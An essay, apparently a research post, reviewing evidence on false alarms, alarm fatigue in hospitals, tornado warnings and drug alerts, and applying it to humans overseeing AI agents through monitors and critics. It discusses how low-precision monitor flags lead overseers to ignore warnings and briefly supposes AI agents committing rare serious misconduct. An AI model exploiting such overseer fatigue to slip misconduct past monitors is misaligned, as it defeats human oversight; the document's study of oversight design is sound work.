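If checking a warning takes 10 minutes and each right warning saves 500, checking is worthwhile when more than 2% of warnings are right. With a precision of 10%, checking 100 warnings takes 1,000 minutes and saves 5,000, so an overseer who ignores them is making an error. With a precision of 1%, the same checking saves only 500 minutes, so ignoring the warnings is correct. The two situations may feel similar to the overseer because nearly every warning is wrong in both.

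When one output in ten was faulty, 50% of Critic A's flags and 24% of Critic B's were correct, so at these stakes it is worth checking every flag from either critic. When Critic A searched for misconduct that occurs once in 10,000 records, only about 0.09% of its flags were correct. Checking those flags would be worthwhile only if a missed case meant losing more than about 11,000 minutes.

An overseer who is short of time can also be right to skip warnings that are worth checking. Suppose a monitor raises sixty warnings a day, 10% of them are correct, and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take ten hours, so an overseer with two hours can check only twelve. But if each check saves 50 minutes on average, the overseer should be given more time for checking, unless their other work saves more than five minutes per minute spent.

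### How fast and how often people respond

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, tested whether people adjust to precision in this way. Participants tracked a target while responding to warnings, of which 25%, 39%, 50%, 61% or 75% were right. They earned bonuses for tracking accurately and answering true alarms quickly, and incurred penalties for doing badly. They responded quickly when precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate precision, responses tended to be either fast or slow. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" given the bonuses and penalties, as reasonable discounting predicts.

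People were less sensible in an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. The researchers told participants to expect 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms to be true, and gave them no way to check any particular alarm. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

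Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when all alarms look alike. If 75% are true, someone who responds to a random 75% is right 62.5% of the time, while someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Matching is still a poor strategy when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, because participants should respond to every alarm if responding is worthwhile on average, and to none if it isn't. Bliss's participants took precision into account but used it badly, perhaps because ignoring alarms altogether felt wrong.

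Gil, Multer and Yeh (2009), in *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings*, found similar behaviour in a setting where a mistake would be fatal. Eight employees of a US government transport research centre looked at pictures of a rail crossing with its gate down and chose whether to stop. The percentage of warnings that meant a train was coming ranged from 23% to 97%, and participants stopped less often when it was lower. In a driving simulator, where the percentage was 40%, 60% or 83%, participants drove around the lowered gates more often when it was lower. This did not significantly shorten their trips.

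Driving around a gate when there is a 40% chance of a train would be a terrible decision on a real road, but a simulated train can't hurt anyone. The participants may therefore have taken the danger less seriously, as well as the warnings. Gil and colleagues also describe an observational study of crossings in Ontario, in which one crossing where half of the warnings were false had a high rate of violations compared with the others. The video recordings could not show why drivers there broke the rules.

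### Alarms that people can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports the four experiments that best separate the three explanations. In them, 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% (d′ = 1.09). The researchers changed only how often containers were faulty, which gave alarm precisions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Participants gained two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

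In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. By the second half, they were responding to about 16% of alarms when 10% were correct, and to nearly all when 70% or 90% were correct. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Responding to a false alarm and ignoring a true one counted equally in the scoring, so ignoring alarms was the best strategy when fewer than half were correct.

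The second experiment let participants check a container, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. With this option, participants rarely ignored alarms. Even at 10% precision, they checked almost every alarm, and nobody ignored more than 90%. The groups with the least precise alarms were the most accurate. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision and 95% at 30%, but only 82% at 70% and 87% at 90%, because participants with more precise alarms often acted on them without checking.

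The extra checks took time away from supply orders. In the three groups with the least precise alarms, participants completed about 61 orders per session block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At 10% precision, checking an alarm gained an average of only 0.4 points more than ignoring it, while each order earned 1.5. Since participants could complete an order roughly every eleven seconds, an eight-second check may well have lost them more points than it gained. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking". Participants seemed to dislike a 10% chance of missing a fault much more than a 10% chance of acting on a false alarm, although both errors lost them the same number of points.

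Making a check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task reduced it more. With the third task, participants ignored most of the alarms at 10% precision, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, they still checked most of them.

Desensitisation doesn't explain these results well. Participants in the first two experiments received about the same number of alarms, with the same precision, but ignored many of them only when they couldn't check them. Those in the second experiment also ignored fewer alarms in its second half than in its first half. Reasonable discounting explains much of the ignoring in the first experiment, and lack of time explains why participants ignored alarms again in the fourth. The experiments used different groups of volunteers, mostly in sessions of less than half an hour, so comparing them provides little evidence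 about what happens over months.

The result suggests that people overseeing AI may tolerate low precision fairly well if they can easily check each warning. A critique that quotes a line of code and explains the problem is closer to the alarms in the second experiment, while a monitor's flag with no stated reason is closer to those in the first, unless the overseer can look through the agent's record quickly.

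### Does exposure dull the response?

The phrase "cry-wolf effect" comes largely from the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). Breznitz warned participants that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and later warned them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heart rate, were weaker after the second warning. Participants may have become desensitised, but they also had good reason to believe the second warning less after the first threat was cancelled. However, people may still check a warning that no longer frightens them.

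Making the warnings reliable again is a more informative test. Gil and colleagues describe an experiment by Chugh and Caird (1999) in which a display in a simulated car warned drivers about rail crossings. The display was perfectly reliable for two blocks of trials, then 83% or 50% reliable for one block, then perfectly reliable again. False alarms slowed the drivers down. In the last block, drivers who had used the 83% version returned to their original speed, but those who had used the 50% version did not, even though both groups said they trusted the display again.

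If the slower group really did trust the display, discounting alone can't explain their delay. Desensitisation or a habit of double-checking might explain it. But stated trust may not be a good guide to behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their actual dependence on it, and found that the correlation between the two was quite low on average.

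According to Gil and colleagues, trials of similar displays on real roads had a worse outcome. Drivers who considered the warnings unreliable stopped using the displays, and their trust did not return. Similarly, an overseer may have good reason to stop reading a critic's warnings, but they then won't notice if its developer improves it, so they can go on ignoring the warnings after that reason is gone.

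In other experiments, people's responses to unreliable warnings did not fade. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 participants look for threats with an imperfect aid while doing a tracking task. Participants followed the aid more as they gained experience, and many eventually followed or disregarded it nearly all the time. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) found that participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging.

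There is little laboratory evidence for desensitisation, but experiments are poorly suited to detecting it, because a nurse may hear more alarms in a week than a participant does in a whole experiment.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's results also suggested that people can trust a warning system in two separate ways: compliance, which means acting on a warning, and reliance, which means relaxing when there is none. In theory, compliance should depend on the system's precision, and reliance should depend on its negative predictive value, which is how often nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning.

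The distinction matters for a critic that warns too readily, like Critic B, whose silences were much more trustworthy than its flags. If its false alarms also made the overseer distrust its silences, Critic B would lose its main advantage.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested for this in an experiment they reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published in a journal in 2007. Thirty-two students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge showed a failure on half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right on 60% of trials, one erring towards false alarms and the other towards misses. Participants in these two groups knew which way their alarm erred.

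| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms only | Alarm with misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged by the alarm | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms | – | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Participants' own d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The two faulty alarms were equally good at telling failures from normal operation (d′ of about 1.4, with the usual correction for perfect scores). They differed only in how readily they warned, with a criterion of −1.5 for the alarm that gave false alarms and +1.5 for the one that missed failures. Participants with the alarm that gave false alarms were significantly slower and less accurate than those with the alarm that missed failures. They also did worse than participants with no alarm, even though their alarm caught every failure.

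Participants whose alarm sometimes gave false warnings still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but they took more than four times as long to respond as participants with the perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

False alarms seemed to reduce reliance too. Participants in the false-alarm group could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, because silence always meant no failure. Yet they were already tracking worse than the perfect-alarm group before any alarm sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone.

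A less worrying explanation is that looking at the gauge early may have been sensible preparation. The alarm sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and twelve seconds after the start, so participants knew they would almost certainly need to read the gauge soon. Dixon and colleagues considered this possibility but pointed out that participants then decided more slowly, not faster. Tracking was also worse with false alarms than with misses, but that difference was not statistically significant.

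The wider evidence is mixed on whether the precision of alerts (the share that are true) affects how much people rely on a system's silence. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found that it did, although precision should have been irrelevant to reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect in their first experiment. When silence was right at least 86% of the time, participants relied on it whether 10% or 50% of the alarms were true.

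Misses can also damage reliance quickly. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants hardly ever checked when the system was silent if 98% of its silences were correct, but they checked about 40% of the time if 93% were. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022), a meta-analysis of 68 data points from eight publications, also found that people adjust their reliance more than their compliance. The meta-analysis covered only situations where people could not check the underlying data.

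False alarms are not always more harmful than misses. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an alert for possible collisions while they did a tracking task. The pilots were more accurate and tracked better when the alert gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of each. The alert was right about 75% of the time, while Dixon and colleagues' alarm had a false-alarm rate of 80%. A moderate bias toward warning may therefore help people, even if an extreme one leaves them worse off than no alarm.

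### When an aid is worse than none

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an automated aid must be to help its users. They collected 35 results from 20 studies that compared people with and without an aid, and fitted a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability, below which people did worse with the aid than without it.

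People with an unreliable aid can do worse than people with none, which is surprising because someone who completely ignored the aid should do no worse. Evidently, people keep using poor aids. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability mattered more when the workload was heavy, apparently because busy people depended on the aid to free their attention for other tasks.

The 70% figure is a rough average. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, and the rest came from other differences between the studies. Reliability here generally means the share of all the aid's judgments that are right, including its decisions not to warn, rather than precision, which is the share of its warnings that are right. Reliability in this sense can mislead badly when faults are rare. For example, Critic B is right about 68.5% of the time, just below the threshold, but an overseer with time for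 400 checks would find more faults with it than with Critic A.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings let researchers study how people respond to false alarms outside the laboratory, where the danger is real and there are years of records. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. Even when one does, it is unlikely to hit a particular house, so a household has some reason to discount the warnings.

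In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes in parts of the United States where different shares of warnings were false (the false-alarm ratio). Using casualty records from 1986 to 2004, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

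Survey results are less consistent. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who considered their local warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. People's perceptions of accuracy partly reflected the actual record of warnings. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no correlation in the southeastern states between the false-alarm ratio people perceived and the actual ratio in their county. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were somewhat more likely to act.

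Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that their statistics did not capture. Surveys rely on what people remember or say they would do, and might miss a small group who ignore warnings and suffer many of the deaths. If false alarms do increase casualties, the most likely cause seems to be that people discount warnings, whether reasonably or mistakenly. Lack of time and desensitisation are implausible causes because most households get few tornado warnings, and Lim and colleagues found no effect of the number of warnings.

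Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that this reduced false alarms but caused forecasters to miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that the forecasters' skill had not changed, so in signal detection terms, their criterion had moved while their discriminability stayed the same. He saw merit in the change because of his casualty findings. But if Lim and colleagues are right that false alarms don't stop people from sheltering, the higher threshold could cause more deaths than it prevents.

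## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

If repeated exposure dulls people's responses to warnings, the effect should be easier to find in hospitals than in short experiments. Researchers have found many unanswered alarms on wards, but they have had much more difficulty showing that earlier useless alarms are the reason.

### Why bedside monitors over-warn

A bedside monitor tracks signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and gives an alarm when one of them crosses a limit. Nurses often leave the limits at the hospital's defaults. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) describes a patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The default upper limit was 130. The monitor gave 15,433 alarms for the high rate and another 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, which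 was not new. The patient's alarms averaged 211 an hour for six days. A higher limit would probably have stopped most of the heart-rate alarms, and a nurse could have switched the rhythm alarms to silent text messages.

Alarm limits can stay at their defaults because nurses lack the authority to change them or find the controls confusing. In a Philadelphia children's hospital where researchers filmed nurses' responses, a nurse needed a physician's order to change the limits. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, asked 30 intensive-care nurses to carry out common tasks on a monitor of the kind they used at work. Most could change ordinary blood pressure limits, but only half could change the lower limit for mean pressure, and only half could troubleshoot a false heart-rhythm alarm.

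Many alarms signal events that end almost immediately. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

Movement causes false alarms too. Brushing one's teeth can produce a trace on an electrocardiogram (ECG) that looks like a deadly rhythm. An ECG shows the heart's electrical activity through several leads, each of which combines the electrodes differently. In one of Drew and colleagues' examples, six of the seven leads seemed to show an emergency, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, neither of which was the normal one.

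*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers also deliberately choose settings with low specificity, which means a high false-alarm rate. They are in much the same position as the banks that report every transfer, because they can expect blame if a monitor misses a cardiac arrest but probably not if it gives a false alarm.

Safeguards against missing a stopped heart can cause false alarms. Each heartbeat produces a tall spike on the ECG. When the heart's main chambers stop, smaller waves may continue, and a monitor that counted them as beats would miss the arrest. Under an American standard, monitors should therefore ignore spikes below 0.15 millivolts. According to Drew and colleagues, manufacturers choose higher cut-offs, such as 0.5 millivolts, and may require a spike that tall in more than one lead. If a patient's spikes are naturally small, the monitor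 then falsely reports that the heart has paused or stopped. One such patient accounted for 45% of all the alarms that the researchers checked by hand.

In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a clear spike. The monitor could have avoided these alarms by using all its leads to better distinguish a stopped heart from a beating one. For the patient with the fast heart rate, the measurement was fine, but the alarm limit was wrong.

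Some alarms remain in use after the medical reason for them has gone. In the 1960s doctors believed that extra heartbeats led to fatal rhythms, so nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs, and manufacturers built alarms to detect them. A trial published in 1989 showed the drugs caused more deaths than a placebo. In 2013 extra heartbeats were still the most common reason for an alarm in Drew and colleagues' study, with 854,901 in a month, though the hospital had made these alarms silent.

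### How many alarms are false?

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, including silent text messages, and the audible ones averaged 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists then examined all 12,671 alarms for six important heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

That percentage covers only one of the questions a nurse might have. In the same study, the figures for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, vary widely depending on what counts as a good alarm.

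| Ventricular tachycardia alarms | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 3,861 | 100% |
| The patient did not have this rhythm | 3,352 | 86.8% |
| The patient had it | 502 | 13.0% |
| The patient had it for at least 30 seconds, long enough to call for treatment | 12 | 0.3% |

The nurse scientists could not classify the other seven. This alarm's precision is 13% if every true alarm counts as correct, and 0.3% if only the 12 that called for treatment do. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died.

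Published figures vary widely, partly because researchers use different definitions. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covers 24 observational studies, in which the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36%. Some researchers counted every alarm and others only certain kinds. Technical alarms, such as those for a noisy signal or a loose lead, made up 31% of Drew and colleagues' total, but most were silent and would be left out of a count of audible alarms. The studies were also generally of low quality, and only four of the 24 met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias.

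Alarms that staff set off themselves are another source of disagreement. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) describes an earlier study by Lawless of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive care unit. Of these, 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment, and 5% led to a change in treatment. The first two groups together make up 94% of the alarms and could fairly be called unimportant, but only the 68% were false.

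Later papers often don't distinguish false alarms from nonactionable ones. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives a combined share of 85–99% for false and clinically insignificant alarms, and Lu and colleagues give the same range for alarms that need no intervention. Sowan and colleagues give almost the same range, 86–99.5%, for "false alarms" alone. Lu and colleagues also cite a study in which 71% of alarms were valid and only 15% were false. When a source claims that up to 99% of hospital alarms are false, the figure is probably the share that were nonactionable.

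### Filming nurses' responses

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) is a video study of 40 children and 36 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The researchers filmed for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They chose patients with many alarms where they could. They used up to six cameras in patients' rooms to capture the monitor, the patient, and every door and window through which a nurse could look in.

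Research assistants and then a physician reviewed the alarms. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and actionable if it was valid and led to, or should have led to, treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were valid but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were valid and 1% actionable. Of the heart-rate alarms in intensive care, 95% were valid but only 1% were actionable, so better sensors alone would have prevented few of them.

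The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The modelled times come from a statistical model fitted to all the responses.

| Nonactionable alarms in the last two hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: modelled | Ward: median | Ward: modelled |
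|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled response times rise steadily in both places, as alarm fatigue would predict, but on the ward the median response time was lowest after the most alarms. Nurses answered half of those alarms within about eight minutes, but a quarter went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. It looks more like nurses kept answering some alarms and left others than like a general dulling of attention, which should slow most responses.

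Slow responses can also cause alarms. A loose sensor keeps alarming until somebody fixes it, so if a nurse is busy elsewhere for an hour, nonactionable alarms accumulate and the next response is late even without alarm fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and they said only that their results were consistent with alarm fatigue.

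In 2017 the team published a larger study that could adjust for several such differences. They filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one medical unit for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable. That is about 21 alarms an hour for each child, and one actionable alarm every 11 hours. If a nurse spent two minutes on each alarm, one child's alarms would take up about 43 minutes of every hour.

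This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how fast nurses responded. Other things did:

| Situation | Adjusted median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more |
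| Child on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min for other children |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

Nurses seem to have been estimating how likely a child was to be in danger, and the researchers interpreted the results the same way. A parent at the bedside would presumably call for help if something looked wrong. The effect of having several patients suggests that lack of time mattered too. The slower responses of experienced nurses are harder to interpret, because these nurses may have become desensitised over the years or learned which alarms can wait.

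Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* also reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms were important. That may be true, but the definition of an actionable alarm could explain part of the result. A nurse who arrives while a child's oxygen is low may treat the child, which makes the alarm actionable. If the nurse arrives ten minutes later and the oxygen has recovered, the same alarm may seem never to have needed a response. There were also only 50 actionable alarms.

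The finding about recent alarms contradicted the team's earlier result. A US government digest of the study, AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), omits this finding and presents the low share of actionable alarms as a reason to address alarm fatigue.

### Newborns in private rooms

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied a Dutch intensive care unit where each newborn has a private room. A camera photographed the doorway every five seconds. Over 2,369 hours, the equipment of ten infants gave 5,967 alarms of the most serious grade, which also went to the nurses' handheld devices. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, a nurse arrived within 90 seconds 26% of the time.

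That figure is less worrying than it sounds because the typical alarm for low oxygen lasted ten seconds, so it had often stopped before anyone could have reached the room. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses also responded more to infants with acute conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, than to those with chronic lung disease. Differences between infants accounted for 30% of the variation in responses.

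The camera could not record nurses who checked from a distance. In a survey of 56 nurses on the unit, most said they first looked at their handheld device and used other information, such as the infant's history, to decide whether to go to the room. Only 23% said they went immediately. Most considered the serious alarms relevant even when no action followed, and did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle. Nurses rarely went to the room for the lower-grade alarms but wanted to keep them.

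Observers followed nine nurses on a general children's unit for 61 hours. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the nurses decided not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the situation was reassuring, for instance when a medical team was already in the room. A count of unanswered alarms includes both these decisions and alarms that nobody noticed.

### Fewer alarms in a simulator

An experiment can change the alarms while keeping the patient the same. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after three mannequins, one of them connected to a monitor, while making phone calls, entering blood results and giving medicine. Half received 18 alarms under the monitor's default settings. The other half received 11, because the researchers had adjusted the settings to the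 patient, which removed seven nonactionable alarms. Both groups received the same eight actionable alarms.

With the adjusted settings, participants responded to 87% of alarms, compared with 69% under the defaults. They rated their workload somewhat lower (52 versus 58 on a standard index). Of the alarms they answered, they handled 2.6% incorrectly, down from 9.5%.

The response rate is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes alarms that needed no response. A participant who answered all eight actionable alarms and ignored the rest would score 44% under the default settings and 73% under the adjusted ones. Participants answered more alarms in total under the defaults, about 12 compared with 9 or 10. The published averages don't show whether the settings affected how many important alarms they missed. The drop in errors is better evidence that fewer alarms helped, but almost half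 of the default alarms were actionable, a far larger share than on a real ward.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate prescriptions and dangerous drug combinations, and usually lets them override the warning. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

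Doctors can be right to override an alert, and the override rate alone doesn't show how often they are. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors had overridden 53%. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about kidney function at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%. Reviewers checked samples of these decisions and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

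*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) investigates why clinicians stop accepting alerts. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, who received both drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

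Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. If clinicians were becoming desensitised to new reminders, acceptance of them should have declined over time, but it did not.

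These results suggest that clinicians reasonably discount repeated reminders, which give them no new information. Lack of time may still matter within a single visit, when clinicians have to divide their attention between the patient and several reminders. The study was observational, and patients who prompt many reminders tend to have more complicated illnesses, so clinicians may have had good medical reasons to put some recommendations off.

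### A sepsis model that missed cases and over-warned

Hospitals also use predictive models that combine many pieces of information into a single risk score, which avoids the problem of separate limits for each signal. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offers one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this model at the University of Michigan's hospital.

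They examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which about 7% involved sepsis. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model had these results:

- It flagged 18% of all stays.
- Its hit rate was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.
- Its false-alarm rate was 17%.
- Its precision was 12%, so about seven flags in eight were wrong.

From these rates, d′ is about 0.5 and c about +0.7, so the model was biased against warning, although doctors receiving its flags would have thought the opposite. Under the bell-curve model, lowering the threshold enough to catch 80% of sepsis cases would mean flagging about 63% of patients without sepsis. No threshold could have made the sepsis model a good detector, because the area under its ROC curve was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

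Doctors had also caught many of the sepsis cases that the model caught. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, fewer than 3% of all the hospital stays it flagged. Wong and colleagues warned of alert fatigue based on these numbers, but they did not measure how clinicians responded.

Epic released a revised version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) reported that the company had changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that Epic's model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Some of its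 apparent skill in hospitals' earlier evaluations came from information such as test orders, which reflect what doctors already suspect.

Even so, a weak model can be useful if the hospital responds to it well. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists received alerts from Epic's model. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. The trial ran for five months in one emergency department, so it can't show whether staff would still respond after years of false alerts.

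### Does exposure to alarms cause the missed responses?

In 2013 The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related incidents. Two years later, Bonafide and colleagues wrote that little empirical data showed that it existed in hospitals. Both statements could be true, because investigators usually infer fatigue after an incident from the lack of a response. In one case, a patient died after several alarms for a low heart rate that no one on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, but it might equally have been a sign of understaffing or of alarms that were too quiet.

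Death counts also can't show how many people would have survived with fewer false alarms. Shanmugham and colleagues cite 566 alarm-related deaths reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. *Just a Nuisance*, a paper from the monitor manufacturer Philips, gives 216 for 2005–2010. Such counts depend on what hospitals choose to report, and "alarm-related" can include wrong settings, silenced alarms and equipment that never gave an alarm. Philips says that at least nine of 35 deaths in Pennsylvania related to bedside monitors were directly attributed to alarm fatigue.

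The studies of response times are better evidence, but their results conflict. The *Systematic Review* found only two that compared nurses' exposure to alarms with their response times, Bonafide's 2015 study and one by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues. In the latter, nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to reach those with the fewest. Exposure to false alarms made no difference. Together with the 2017 result, this suggests that nurses respond more slowly to certain patients, perhaps because they know those patients' alarms rarely matter, rather than being worn down by false alarms over a shift.

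Researchers also have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes. Some measure response times and others use questionnaires about stress, trust and noise. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 German nurses and found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The Dutch nurses did not feel overwhelmed, but they usually did not go to the room within 90 seconds. Response times and questionnaires can therefore give different results for the same person, because feeling exhausted by alarms is not the same as failing to answer them.

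Strong evidence shows that most bedside alarms need no action and that nurses leave many unanswered. There is fairly good evidence that nurses use what they know about the patient to decide which alarms to answer. There is weak evidence that exposure to alarms itself makes nurses miss ones they would otherwise have answered, though nobody has ruled this out, especially over years. Trials that change the number of alarms on real wards test this better than any of these observational studies.

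### What carries over to AI oversight

Several features of hospital alarms probably apply to people who oversee AI systems:

- Serious events are rare, which keeps precision low. Actionable alarms made up 0.4% of the total on the Philadelphia unit, and serious misconduct by AI agents may be rarer still.
- Better accuracy doesn't remove warnings that are true but unimportant, like the heart-rate alarms that were 95% valid and 1% actionable.
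- A few sources can produce most of the warnings. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that Drew and colleagues checked, and one badly configured agent or project could dominate a monitor's flags in the same way.
- Repeating a warning that somebody has already considered makes people less likely to act on it, if Ancker and colleagues' result holds outside medicine.
- Manufacturers and AI developers both have reason to fear a missed disaster more than a wasted check.

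Other features carry over badly or not at all:

- Nurses know their patients, and can often judge an alarm from a diagnosis or a glance through a window. A person who oversees hundreds of agents may know almost nothing about the task behind a flag, so an ignored flag is less likely to reflect good judgment.
- Many bedside alarms stop by themselves within seconds, and waiting shows the nurse which ones matter. A deleted database doesn't come back if the overseer waits.
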